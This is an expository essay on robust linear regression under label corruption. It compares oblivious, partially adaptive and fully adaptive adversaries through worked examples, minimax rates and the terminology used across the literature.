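# Oblivious, partially adaptive and fully adaptive adversaries in regression with corrupted labels

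## Linear regression with corrupted labels, and what a guarantee promises

Linear regression predicts a number, the label y, from a feature vector x of d measurements. For example, it might predict a house's price from its floor area, age and location. The method assumes that the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and it estimates the weights from n data points, each consisting of a feature vector and its label. Robust regression deals with the case where some labels are plainly wrong, perhaps because a sensor failed, a clerk typed an extra zero, or someone wanted the fit to come out in their favour. Theorists model all these causes as a single adversary who overwrites a fraction of the labels to spoil the estimate. A method that works against this adversary also works against any accident the adversary could have produced. The three standard adversaries (oblivious, partially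 adaptive and fully adaptive) differ in what they see before choosing which labels to change and what values to give them.

The problem is about as old as regression. Legendre, who published the method of least squares in 1805, already advised rejecting equations with errors too large to be admissible (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015, *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*). This advice is sound when the bad labels stand out, but often they don't. Loh warns in lecture notes on robust statistics that outliers may be hard to recognise without first having a fairly robust fit, and that several outliers can mask one another.

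### The model

Bhatia and colleagues write each label as the sum of three parts:

y_i = ⟨w*, x_i⟩ + ε_i + b_i, for i = 1, …, n.

Here w* is the true model, the vector of d coefficients that generated the clean labels, and ⟨w*, x_i⟩ is the weighted sum of the features of point i. Every point has ordinary noise ε_i, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The corruption b_i is zero for most points and non-zero for at most αn of them, where α is the corruption rate. The learner sees only the features and the final labels, and must produce an estimate ŵ close to w* without knowing which labels are corrupted. Error means the distance ‖ŵ − w*‖ unless stated otherwise.

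A non-zero b_i can be any size, which is a real improvement over some earlier work. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) describes an earlier method, for a wider family of regression problems, whose guarantee requires corruptions below a constant size and covers only about √n of them. In a data set of a million points, that is roughly a thousand bad labels. The adversary in the model above may corrupt a constant fraction of the labels, but it may not change the features, which is an important restriction.

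### One bad label is enough for least squares

Take a single feature and four points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4. Let the true coefficient be 2 and leave out the noise, so that the clean labels are 2, 4, 6, 8. Least squares picks the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors, which for a line through the origin is

ŵ = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i² = 60/30 = 2.

Now the adversary changes the third label from 6 to 6 + b. The numerator becomes 60 + 3b, and the slope becomes 2 + b/10. A third label of 16 gives a slope of 3, and a third label of 10,006 gives a slope of 1,002. To make least squares return a slope of −5, the adversary sets b = −70, which makes the third label −64. Changing one label out of four can therefore move the estimate to any value. Changing one label in a million can do the same with a larger b, since the model does not limit the size of b.

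The three clean points still lie exactly on the line y = 2x, and no other line through the origin passes through even two of the four. So the data still contain enough information to find w*, and the error comes from using least squares. Least absolute deviations, the estimator that minimises the sum of absolute errors, returns exactly 2 here whatever the third label is, because moving the slope away from 2 by t adds 7t to the total error on the three clean points and reduces the error on the corrupted one by at most 3t.

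### With and without noise

That argument relied on the clean labels being exact. Mukhoty and colleagues call this noiseless setting "pure" corruption, and they call the noisy setting, where the clean labels carry Gaussian noise, "hybrid".

In the noiseless setting, every clean point satisfies y_i = ⟨w*, x_i⟩ exactly, so if a candidate model fits most of the points exactly, that is strong evidence that it is w*. An estimator may therefore be able to recover w* without error. In the noisy setting, no candidate fits most of the points exactly, including w*. A label that is 2σ from its prediction may be clean but have unusually large noise, or the adversary may have corrupted it. Even without an adversary, least squares on n noisy points has an error of order σ√(d/n), so the best possible guarantee is an error that shrinks as n grows.

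The same algorithm can therefore have two different guarantees. Mukhoty and colleagues analyse their method SVAM, which refits the regression repeatedly, each time giving more of the weight to points near the current fit. For corruption rates below a fixed constant, and an adversary that chooses in advance which points to corrupt, SVAM converges to w* itself when there is no noise. With noise, their bound on the squared error is of order σ² times the larger of α^(2/3) and √(d log n / n), and only the second of these shrinks with more data.

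Exact recovery is not guaranteed even in a noiseless setting. Mukhoty and colleagues point to Sever, a general-purpose method that filters out suspicious points, whose error stays bounded away from zero in that setting.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest guarantee in common use concerns the breakdown point, the largest corruption rate at which an estimator's error stays bounded. In a list of 101 numbers, for example, a single bad one can move the mean anywhere, but the median stays within the range of the good ones until 51 are bad. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) instead follows a 1983 definition by Donoho and Huber, the smallest fraction of bad points that can cause breakdown, which gives 1/101 for the mean and 51/101 for the median. The largest fraction that cannot cause breakdown is one data point lower in each case, at 0 and 50/101.

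Regression also cannot tolerate corruption of half or more of the labels when the adversary knows w*. Bhatia and colleagues explain that such an adversary can choose a false coefficient vector and replace labels with its predictions. If two of the four labels above follow y = 2x and the other two follow y = 5x, no algorithm can tell which pair is genuine.

An estimator whose error never exceeds 1,000σ has not broken down, but its error may still be too large for it to be useful. Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, argues against using the breakdown point as the main measure of robustness because a procedure with a high breakdown point may fall short of the best achievable error, while good performance in the contamination model described below implies a high breakdown point.

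Exact recovery, at the other extreme, means finding w* with zero error, which is possible only when the clean labels have no noise. Least absolute deviations achieved it in the example above, returning 2 whether the third label was 16 or 10,006. For iterative algorithms, "exact" means something slightly looser: the error falls below any chosen tolerance if the algorithm runs long enough. This usually takes few iterations. In the analysis by Bhatia and colleagues, the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the total size of the corruptions, so making every corruption a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of iterations.

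The natural counterpart for noisy data is consistency, which means that the error tends to zero as n grows while d and α stay fixed. With σ = 1 and d = 10, an estimator with error √(d/n) is consistent, and its error falls from 0.1 at n = 1,000 to 0.01 at n = 100,000. If the error is instead √(d/n) + α with α = 0.05, it falls only from 0.15 to 0.06 and stays above 0.05 however large n is. Mukhoty and colleagues use "consistent" in a weaker sense for SVAM, whose error vanishes when n grows and α also tends to zero. SVAM's guarantee was still an advance, since by their account two earlier algorithms kept a squared error of order σ² even in that limit.

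Unlike these three properties, which belong to a particular estimator, the minimax rate is a property of the problem. It is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, up to constant factors, where the worst case is taken over all true models and everything the adversary may do. With clean labels and well-behaved features, the rate is σ√(d/n). At σ = 1, d = 10 and n = 1,000 it is about 0.1, so no method can guarantee an error of 0.001. Establishing a minimax rate takes two proofs, one that some estimator attains it and one that no estimator can do better. Neither proof has to account for computing time, and the estimator in the first is sometimes impossible to run on data with many features.

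### Why clean features matter

Least absolute deviations recovered the true slope of 2 for any value of the third label. Now suppose the adversary can replace the whole third point, and swaps (3, 6) for (100, −500), which lies on the line y = −5x. At a slope of 2, the three clean points have no error and the bad point has an error of 700. At a slope of −5, the bad point has no error and the clean points have a total error of 7 + 14 + 28 = 49. The estimator therefore returns −5. Because the bad point's x-value is so large, a small change in slope affects its error more than the errors of the other three points combined. Statisticians call such a point a leverage point.

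Legendre's rule of rejecting the largest errors makes matters worse here. Least squares on the same four points gives a slope of about −4.99. The corrupted point then misses the line by about 1.5 and the clean point at x = 4 misses it by about 28, so the rule discards clean data first.

This is a general weakness. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, summarise classical results showing that one point corrupted in both features and label can have an unbounded effect on least absolute deviations and on Huber regression, which penalises small errors by their square and large ones by their absolute value. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* gives least absolute deviations a breakdown point of 1/n when whole points can be replaced, no better than least squares. Least trimmed squares, which fits only the points with the smallest errors,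 can reach about 1/2. The ranking changes when outliers cannot corrupt the features. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, studied designs fixed by the experimenter and found breakdown behaviour "quite different" from the usual case. Some simple estimators then reach the highest breakdown point possible for any reasonable method, but least absolute deviations and Huber regression remain considerably worse.

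To handle bad features, Pensia and colleagues first filter the data using the features alone. They remove points until the remaining feature vectors have roughly the spread that clean ones should have in every direction, and then run an ordinary robust regression on what is left. With Gaussian features, Huber regression after this filter has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + α√log(1/α)), ignoring a term for the probability of failure. This error is close to the best possible. The filter requires some knowledge of how clean features are distributed.

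### Huber's contamination model as the reference point

The best possible error in that comparison comes from a model that Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992, made standard for estimating the centre of a distribution. Its regression version draws every data point independently from the mixture

(x, y) ~ (1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the clean distribution with true model w*, and Q is any distribution at all over features and labels together. About αn points are thus outliers, and an outlier may have arbitrary features as well as an arbitrary label. (Mukhoty and colleagues also attach Huber's name to the oblivious adversary, who changes labels only. That is a much more restricted opponent.)

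For Gaussian features and noise, the minimax rate in Huber's model is

σ(√(d/n) + α),

provided α stays below some constant smaller than 1/2. The first term is the price of noise and the second is the price of contamination. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, showed that rates in this model generally split into two such parts.

The term σα comes from an argument about two candidate models, w₁ and w₂, at distance δ, with data densities p₁ and p₂. The total variation distance between them, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, is at most δ/(πσ) for standard Gaussian features. If that distance equals α/(1 − α), the adversary can fill in whichever density is lower at each point, until the contaminated data have density (1 − α)·max(p₁, p₂) in both cases. If the distance is smaller, the adversary has outlier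 mass left over and distributes it identically in both cases. Either way, the two contaminated datasets have the same distribution, so no estimator can tell the models apart. At α = 0.1 this works for models about 0.35σ apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.17σ for one of them, however large the sample. The outliers lie where the other model would put clean data, so they need not be extreme.

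Gao used regression depth for the other half of the proof. For a candidate w and a direction v, the score is the fraction of points at which the error y − ⟨w, x⟩ and the projection ⟨v, x⟩ do not have opposite signs. The depth of w is its lowest score over all directions, and the estimate is the deepest candidate. For the true model, the score is near one half in every direction because the noise is as often positive as negative. Outliers making up a fraction α of the data can change any of these fractions by at most α, however far away they lie. Finding the deepest candidate is computationally intractable when d is large, but *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several polynomial-time algorithms that come close to the same rate.

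The formula also implies that contamination does not increase the error, up to constants, as long as α is below √(d/n), because the noise term then dominates. This allows about √(nd) outliers. With d = 10, that is 100 outliers among 1,000 points (10%) or 1,000 among 100,000 (1%), so the tolerated fraction falls as n grows. When α is above √(d/n), the σα term dominates, and at any fixed α consistency is impossible.

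An adversary confined to labels is not necessarily less harmful than Huber contamination, because one with full knowledge can corrupt the most informative points. Huber's outliers may have any features, but they arrive independently of the clean points and cannot replace chosen ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that clean features make consistent estimation possible again at a small constant α if every label has the same probability of corruption, but that the σα term returns if this probability may vary with the features and only its average is bounded.

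## The three adversaries defined by what they see before each choice

With clean features, consistency turned out to depend on whether the adversary can aim at particular points. Aiming is only one of its possible powers. An adversary has two choices to make, namely which labels to corrupt and what to write there, and it may know everything when it makes one of them and nothing when it makes the other. Mukhoty and colleagues sort adversaries in this way. The information that matters is the features, the clean labels and the true model w*. (Anyone who has all of these also has the noise, since ε_i is the clean label minus ⟨w*, x_i⟩.)

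### The order of moves

An adversary's knowledge depends on when it must commit to its choices, so the clearest definitions list the moves in order. In each definition, the adversary corrupts k = αn of the n labels, and its "positions" are the points whose labels it corrupts.

The oblivious adversary moves before there are any data. It picks k positions, and for each one it draws a value from a distribution it has already settled on. Only afterwards do the features and w* come into being, and with them the clean labels of the remaining points. (Here the value replaces the label. In other papers the adversary adds it to the clean label, which changes some results.)

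The partially adaptive adversary also picks its k positions at the start. It then sees the features, w* and all n clean labels. It can replace the labels at its k positions with any values, but it can't change the positions.

The fully adaptive adversary sees the features, w* and the clean labels before making any choice. It then uses them to choose which k labels to corrupt and what values to give them.

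| Adversary | What it knows when picking positions | What it knows when writing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partially adaptive | Nothing | Features, clean labels, w* |
| Fully adaptive | Features, clean labels, w* | Features, clean labels, w* |
| No standard name | Features, clean labels, w* | Nothing |

Suppose a dataset has five records with a single feature, x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 12, a true slope of 2 and no noise. The clean labels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 24, and the adversary may change one of them. The oblivious adversary has committed to writing 7 in record 2, so it replaces the 4 with a value chosen without seeing the data. The partially adaptive adversary has also committed to record 2, but it can read the data before choosing the label. It wants the learner to estimate a slope of −1, so it sees that x = 2 there and writes −2. The fully adaptive adversary reads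 all five records before choosing record 5, where it writes −12 to match the same slope of −1.

Least absolute deviations still returns 2 in the first two cases, because moving the slope away from 2 by t adds 20t to the total error on the four clean points and reduces the error on the corrupted one by at most 2t. In the third case it returns −1, because a slope of 2 gives an error of 36 on record 5, while a slope of −1 gives a total error of 30 on the four clean points. An adversary that picks its position blindly has a one in five chance of choosing record 5, while the fully adaptive adversary always chooses it.

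Real data sources can resemble each of the three adversaries. Faulty camera pixels resemble the oblivious one. Mukhoty and colleagues give the example of pixels that misfire with a certain probability, whatever the camera is pointing at. *Consistent Robust Regression*, by Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, uses a similar example, a few pixels that have stopped responding, and points out that such errors are systematic, so Gaussian noise is a bad model for them. The corruption is still oblivious, because a dead pixel's output does not depend on the scene.

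For the partially adaptive adversary, Mukhoty and colleagues suggest an attacker who has installed malware on some users' machines. The attacker can't choose which machines get infected, but can manipulate the data from those that are at will. The fully adaptive model fits a data holder who can edit any record, such as an employee with write access to a company's sales table who can read every row before deciding which few to alter.

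### Positions picked blindly are as good as random

Definitions of the oblivious adversary differ somewhat. In the version above, it draws its values independently from one distribution. Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues let it choose positions and values in any way, as long as it chooses without any knowledge of the features, w* or the noise.

The extra freedom in choosing positions does not help the adversary when the data points are independent draws from the same distribution. The learner can shuffle the records before fitting, which turns any list of positions fixed in advance into a uniformly random set of k points. The same is true of the partially adaptive adversary's list.

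This argument holds only if the record number carries no information. If a clinic enters patients in order of age and the adversary knows this, then "the last hundred records" is an informed choice even before the first patient arrives. This case is not mentioned in the definitions, but it can matter when they are applied to sorted or time-stamped data.

### Each adversary can imitate the weaker ones

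The partially adaptive adversary can do anything the oblivious one can. It can commit to the same positions, ignore everything it then sees, and write the values it chose at the start. If the oblivious adversary instead adds amounts to the clean labels, the partially adaptive one can read each clean label and write the sum. The fully adaptive adversary can imitate the partially adaptive one by choosing its positions before it looks at the data.

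The same thing in symbols shows what a proof has to deliver. Fix w*, an estimator and an error level r. Write S for the positions and v for the values that the adversary writes there. The chance that the estimator's error exceeds r, in the worst case, is

- oblivious: the maximum over S and v of P(error > r),
- partially adaptive: the maximum over S of P(some v gives error > r),
- fully adaptive: P(some S and some v give error > r).

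Each quantity is at least as large as the one above it. (This order still holds if the oblivious adversary draws v at random, because it does no better than with its best fixed v.) A guarantee against a stronger adversary therefore holds against a weaker one with the same α, error and probability. An impossibility result against a weaker adversary also holds against a stronger one, so if no estimator can achieve some error against the oblivious adversary, none can achieve it against the other two.

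The position of the word "some" also explains why proofs are harder against a fully adaptive adversary. Against a partially adaptive adversary, a proof only has to show that a given set of positions is harmless with high probability. Against a fully adaptive one, it has to show that every set is harmless at once, because the adversary can choose the worst set after seeing the data. With 100 corruptions among 1,000 points, there are about 6 × 10^139 sets. This is why Bhatia and colleagues require the regression to stay well conditioned on every subset of a given size.

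Mukhoty and colleagues prove that SVAM, their reweighting method, achieves exact recovery on noiseless data for corruption rates up to 18% against the partially adaptive adversary, but only up to 0.36% against the fully adaptive one. Part of this fifty-fold gap may come from the proof, since neither figure is an upper limit on the corruption SVAM can tolerate.

The ordering compares adversaries at the same corruption rate. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, report that methods built for adversaries who look at the data failed in their experiments once an oblivious adversary corrupted nearly all the labels. This doesn't contradict the ordering, because those methods had no guarantee at such rates.

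Some models corrupt each label independently with probability α, so the number of corruptions varies. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this number has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. A little slack in α is enough to handle the variation, since a guarantee that allows 1,100 corruptions covers all but roughly one data set in 2,000.

### How much the choice of positions can be worth

The imitation argument shows that choosing positions never hurts the adversary, but not how much it helps. Two standard adversaries in the theory of learning yes-or-no classifications from examples differ on this same point. Coin flips decide which examples the "malicious" noise adversary may corrupt, while the "nasty" noise adversary picks them itself after seeing the data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also defines a "strong" malicious adversary,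 who sees the whole data set and all the coin flips before changing anything. This adversary moves in the same order as the partially adaptive one, but it may change the features as well as the label.

If the learner has unlimited computing time, letting the adversary choose which positions to corrupt roughly doubles the best error the learner can guarantee. Blanc and colleagues cite earlier results that the best error a deterministic prediction rule can guarantee is α/(1 − α) under malicious noise and 2α under nasty noise. With 10% corruption, these are about 11% and 20%.

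For efficient (polynomial-time) algorithms, the answer depends on what the learner knows about the features. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient learner must handle every possible distribution of examples, anything it can learn under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error at most about α larger. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Some problems can be learned efficiently at one rate of malicious noise but not at a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise. This second result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption.

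The gap comes from a construction in which the labels in one small region of the feature space encode a secret key, with a lot of repetition. Without the key, the labels everywhere else look random. An adversary that chooses positions can use its whole budget on the small region, while one that has to take random positions uses most of its budget elsewhere. The numbers don't carry over to linear regression, which has no hidden keys, but choosing positions still helps the adversary when a few points hold much of the information, as record 5 did above.

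### Informed positions with uninformed labels

The adversary in the last row of the table chooses its positions after seeing the data, but must write values it chose in advance. It has no name in the paper by Mukhoty and colleagues or in the other papers on corrupted labels discussed here. Such corruption could occur in practice, for example if a database field with room for four digits stores a 0 whenever the true value is longer. The clean label then determines which records are corrupted, and the corrupted value is always 0.

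This adversary is at least as strong as the oblivious one and no stronger than the fully adaptive one, by the same imitation argument. It can't be ranked against the partially adaptive adversary in general, because neither can imitate the other.

An example shows how much damage an adversary can do just by choosing which labels to corrupt. Suppose each point has one feature, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the labels have Gaussian noise. Because |y − wx| = |xy − w| when x is ±1, least absolute deviations returns the median of the products x_i y_i. In clean data, these products are distributed symmetrically around w*. Suppose an adversary then replaces 10% of the labels with −1,000σ, where |w*| is much smaller than 1,000σ.

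When the positions are random, half of the corrupted products land far below w* and half far above, so in a large sample the median stays where it was. An adversary that writes the same number but chooses the positions will corrupt only points with x = +1 whose product lies above w*. All the corrupted products then land far below w*, and the median drops to the original 40th percentile, about 0.25σ under w*. More data does not reduce this error. A partially adaptive adversary, which can tailor every label but has to accept random positions, can shift this estimate by at most about 0.14σ at the same corruption rate.

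An adversary can also use informed positions to make up for uninformed labels by placing a label where it fits the rival model. In the five-record example, suppose that the adversary has to write −12 somewhere and wants to support a slope of −1. It only has to find a record where a slope of −1 predicts −12, such as record 5. A large data set will often contain many points where a predetermined value agrees with the rival model.

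Mukhoty and colleagues tested combinations of this kind. With 1,000 points, 10 features and 15% corruption, they crossed three ways of picking positions (at random, by the size of the clean label, or by leverage) with three ways of corrupting the label (flipping its sign, setting it to a constant, or using a rival model). Constant labels were the easiest for SVAM, which converged after one iteration however the adversary picked the positions. This result is mildly reassuring, but the clean labels had no noise, so the tests could not have shown a shift like the 0.25σ above.

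### Where the three terms come from

The oblivious adversary began as an assumption in theorems that were not about adversaries. Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, started from a problem in face recognition and proved that minimising a sum of absolute values can recover a sparse signal (one with few non-zero entries) even when nearly all the observations are corrupt. Their result covers errors of any size, but only for "almost all sign-and-support patterns", meaning combinations of positions and directions. An adversary who knew the measurement matrix could look for one of the exceptions. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, proved a similar guarantee for measurements sampled at random from the rows of an orthogonal matrix, again with nearly 100% corruption.

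Bhatia and colleagues made this restriction explicit in 2015, observing that the earlier results need the corruptions to be "oblivious of" the features and w*. They considered instead an "adaptive" adversary that sees the features, the clean labels and the noise before choosing which labels to corrupt and by how much. They even allow w* to be chosen after the features. Their adversary is now called fully adaptive.

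Two years later, Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues treated the oblivious/adaptive distinction as a standard way to classify the literature. They list four earlier papers as oblivious and three as adaptive. One of the adaptive papers, by Chen and Dalalyan, is from 2010, so guarantees against adaptive adversaries are older than the 2015 paper. They also use the phrase "fully adaptive" in passing, although there was not yet a partially adaptive adversary to contrast it with. Suggala and colleagues kept the two-way split in 2019, but called the stronger adversary "malicious" as well as "adaptive".

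The middle category seems to come from *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared at a conference in 2019. It is the earliest paper discussed here to use the term "partially adaptive", for an adversary that must choose which labels to corrupt before the features exist or w* is known, but sets the values of the corruptions knowing both. Mukhoty and colleagues add that their results extend to a fully adaptive adversary, with a smaller breakdown point.

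However, their comparison with earlier work blurs the new distinction. Their summary table labels both their result and that of Bhatia and colleagues "Adaptive". For Gaussian features, they report a breakdown point above 1/5.25, or about 19%, and call it far superior to the earlier figure of about 1/60. But the 19% figure assumes the corrupted positions are fixed in advance, while the 1/60 figure holds against an adversary that chooses them. Some of the improvement may be real, but the comparison can't show how much because the two results assume different adversaries.

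### One name for different adversaries

"Huber" is the name most likely to mislead, because Mukhoty and colleagues use it for the oblivious adversary, while most statisticians use it for outliers with arbitrary features. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) shows how both uses arose. When the mixture describes only the noise, and the noise is independent of the features, it is an instance of Huber's model and also what the regression literature calls oblivious contamination. The usual Huber model applies the mixture to features and labels jointly.

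Consistent estimation is possible in the first case even with α close to 1, whereas the second has the σα limit. Readers told that a method tolerates "Huber noise" therefore need to check whether the features were clean.

The confusion also appears in the literature's own surveys. Prasad and co-authors proposed a robust form of gradient descent in 2018. Mukhoty and colleagues say it addresses only an "oblivious/Huber" adversary, while Suggala and colleagues list it among the methods for adversaries who look at the data first.

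The term "adaptive" also has more than one meaning. Suggala and colleagues write that no estimator can be consistent against an adaptive adversary, while Diakonikolas and colleagues call their model with equal corruption probabilities "adaptive contamination", and consistency is possible in it. Both statements can be true because the adversaries differ. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' model, a corrupted label may depend on its own point's features but not on the rest of the sample, and the adversary can't choose which labels to corrupt. This adversary is therefore closer to the partially adaptive one, but somewhat weaker.

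Terminology can be inconsistent even within one paper. Mukhoty and colleagues prove that SVAM tolerates 18% corruption by a partially adaptive adversary, then describe that figure as a breakdown point against an oblivious adversary. The description is true by the ordering above, but it is weaker than what they proved.

"Oblivious" can also mean that the adversary commits to a corrupted distribution of whole data points before the sample is drawn, as in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022). Notation also varies between papers. In *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020), an adversary who is oblivious to the features can corrupt all but a fraction α of the labels, so an α of 0.01 means a corruption rate of 99%.

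## What knowledge of the true model, the noise and the algorithm adds

In Mukhoty and colleagues' definitions, an adversary knows either all of the data and w* or none of it when it makes a choice. This keeps the definitions short, but it doesn't show which piece of information makes the adversary more harmful. Someone who can keep only some things secret would need to know that to decide whether to protect the features, the fitted coefficients or the code.

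### Hiding the true model

Suppose an adversary knows everything except w*. Write F(w, s) for the probability that the estimator's error exceeds r when the true model is w and the adversary follows strategy s, where a strategy is a rule that turns whatever the adversary sees into corrupted labels. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every w and every s, so the failure probability it can promise is

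max over w and s of F(w, s).

An adversary who knows w* can use a different strategy s for each w. The most it can achieve is the maximum over w of the maximum over s of F(w, s), which is also the worst case for an adversary who doesn't know w*. That adversary could choose the best strategy against the actual w* by chance, and the guarantee already covers that case. Hiding w* therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

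On noiseless data, for example, an adversary who replaces labels can carry out the rival-model attack without knowing the true coefficients w*. Bhatia and colleagues write the attack's corruptions as b_i = ⟨w̃ − w*, x_i⟩, where w̃ is the false coefficient vector. Adding b_i to the clean label ⟨w*, x_i⟩ gives ⟨w̃, x_i⟩, which doesn't involve w*. The adversary therefore needs only the features and a w̃ that differs from w*, and almost any guess will do.

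Other definitions let the adversary know w*. For d'Orsi and colleagues, an "oblivious" adversary is ignorant only of the features, and their main guarantee holds for every w*. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, study a weak adversary who must choose the corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. Even this adversary knows the clean distribution, which in regression includes w*.

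### A true model drawn from a known distribution

The argument depends on taking the worst case over w*. If w* comes from a known distribution and the guarantee only covers the average over that distribution, hiding w* from the adversary can help the learner.

Suppose four noiseless records have x = 1, 2, 3, 4, and the true slope is 2 or 5 with equal probability. The learner and the adversary both know this. The adversary sees the features but not the labels, and may replace two of the four labels. The learner picks the slope that fits more labels and flips a coin if there is a tie.

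An adversary who knows the slope writes labels that fit the other possible slope. This always produces a tie, so the learner fails half the time. If the adversary doesn't know the slope, it has to guess which one to write labels for. Half the time it guesses the true slope and changes nothing, so hiding the slope cuts the average failure rate from one half to one quarter. The worst-case rate is still one half, because the adversary may write 5x when the true slope is 2.

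A known distribution does not always make the learner's task easier. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that two broad families of algorithms cannot improve on an error of order σα under uniform-rate contamination, where every label has the same chance of corruption. This is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can. The limit holds even when the direction of w* is uniformly random and the learner knows this. But the adversary in their construction knows the direction, so we can't infer from this result how much hiding it from the adversary would help the learner.

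### A true model chosen after the features

So far w* has been fixed without regard to the features. Bhatia and colleagues allow someone to choose it after seeing them, and they call a guarantee that survives this "universal". The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- fixed model: for every w*, with high probability over the features, the estimator succeeds,
- universal: with high probability over the features, the estimator succeeds for every w*.

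An artificial estimator shows the difference between a guarantee for a w* fixed in advance and one for a w* chosen after seeing the features. It recovers w* exactly unless w* equals the first feature vector, x_1, in which case it returns zero. If the features are Gaussian, a w* fixed in advance equals x_1 with probability zero, so the first guarantee holds. Someone who sees the features can set w* = x_1 and make the estimator fail every time.

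The difference between a guarantee for a fixed model and a universal guarantee matters when the same features are used with many true models. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (Dalalyan and Thompson, 2019) describes a communication problem of this kind. A sender encodes a message w* as the n numbers ⟨w*, x_i⟩, an adversary corrupts some of them, and the receiver, who knows the features, recovers the message by regression. Suppose the sender has a million messages ready before drawing the features, and the guarantee for a fixed model has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Up to 1,000 messages may fail on average, and an adversary with some influence over what gets sent could look for them. Under a universal guarantee with the same failure probability, 999 out of 1,000 draws of the features work for every possible message.

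Bhatia and colleagues prove a universal guarantee in which only the features are random. They show that, with high probability, the features have properties that allow exact recovery, whatever w* is and whichever small fraction of the labels the adversary corrupts. They say that the earlier results of Wright and Ma and of Nguyen and Tran hold only for a fixed w*.

Universality often needs no extra argument when the corruptions are amounts added to the clean labels. Adding ⟨v, x_i⟩ to every label moves the estimate of least absolute deviations, or of Huber regression, by exactly v, so the error depends on the features, the noise and the added amounts, but not on w*. This is why d'Orsi and colleagues can state their guarantee for Huber regression with Gaussian features in the universal form.

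The same paper has a faster algorithm that lacks this property. It estimates coefficient j by the median of y_i/x_ij, where y_i is the label of point i and x_ij is its feature j, then subtracts the fitted values from the labels and repeats on fresh data. In the first round, all the other coefficients act as extra noise, so a larger w* takes more rounds. The guarantee therefore holds for a fixed w*, and the algorithm needs an upper bound on the length of w*. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of that bound.

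Both of these guarantees cover an adversary who knows w*, since each allows any w* together with any corruptions fixed before the features are drawn. The reason to ask for a universal guarantee is therefore that w* itself may depend on the features, not that the adversary may know w*.

### Working out the true model from the data

In practice, it's hard to hide w* from an attacker who sees the clean labels. Without noise, d records with linearly independent features determine w* exactly. With noise, the attacker can estimate w* by least squares, with an error of about 0.1 when σ = 1, d = 10 and n = 1,000. The attacker's task is easier than the learner's because the attacker uses uncorrupted labels.

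An attacker who sees only some of the clean labels estimates w* somewhat less accurately. The partially adaptive adversary is defined as seeing all n clean labels, but malware on a tenth of the machines may reveal only the records from those machines. With 100 records, least squares has an error of about 0.3, which is still small enough for the attacker to choose a rival model well away from w*. Keeping w* secret gives real protection only against an attacker who can't see the clean labels, and then only on average, as in the example with two slopes.

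### Hiding the algorithm

The argument about w* applies to the algorithm as well. A guarantee for a particular algorithm covers every adversary strategy, including the worst one for that algorithm, so keeping the code secret doesn't improve the guarantee. In lower bounds on the minimax rate, the learner likewise fixes an estimator first and the adversary then responds to it.

An attacker who knows where a reweighting method starts could put the rival model there. Mukhoty and colleagues warn that if such a method starts close to the rival model, it gives the corrupted points large weights and may converge to the rival. Their own method, SVAM, begins by giving all points nearly equal weight. In their tests on noiseless data, it reached w* even when started at the rival model.

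The learner can usefully hide its random draws if it makes them after the adversary has finished. Blanc and Valiant rely on this when they run an algorithm on a random subsample of the corrupted data. With 10,000 records, 100 corruptions and a subsample of 100, an adversary who can't predict the draw gets one corrupted record into the subsample on average, while one who knew the random seed could corrupt all 100 records in it. Hiding which of several algorithms the learner will run can help in the same way, if the learner picks one at random after the data are final.

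### Hiding the noise

An adversary that sees the clean data can compute the noise if it knows w*. If it doesn't, it can estimate the noise with the residuals from its own least-squares fit, which differ from the true noise by only about 0.1σ in the example with 1,000 records.

Knowing the noise at a point the adversary has already chosen is of little use, because replacing the label also removes the noise. Knowing the noise helps more in choosing which points to corrupt. The earlier example with x = ±1 isolates this effect, because no point there has more informative features than another. Choosing points by their noise raised the shift in the estimate from about 0.14σ to 0.25σ. For small α, the ratio of the two shifts approaches two, because about half of the points chosen without seeing the noise already had products x_i y_i below w*.

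A factor of two does not show up in a rate. Under varying-rate contamination, where the chance of corruption may depend on the features but not on the noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues find the minimax rate σ(√(d/n) + α). Dalalyan and Thompson allow a stronger adversary, who may overwrite any αn labels after seeing everything, including the noise. They analyse a version of Huber regression with an added penalty that favours models with few non-zero coefficients. If all d coefficients may be non-zero and the features are independent standard Gaussians, its error is, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, at most a constant times

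σ(√(d log(d/δ)/n) + α log(n/δ)).

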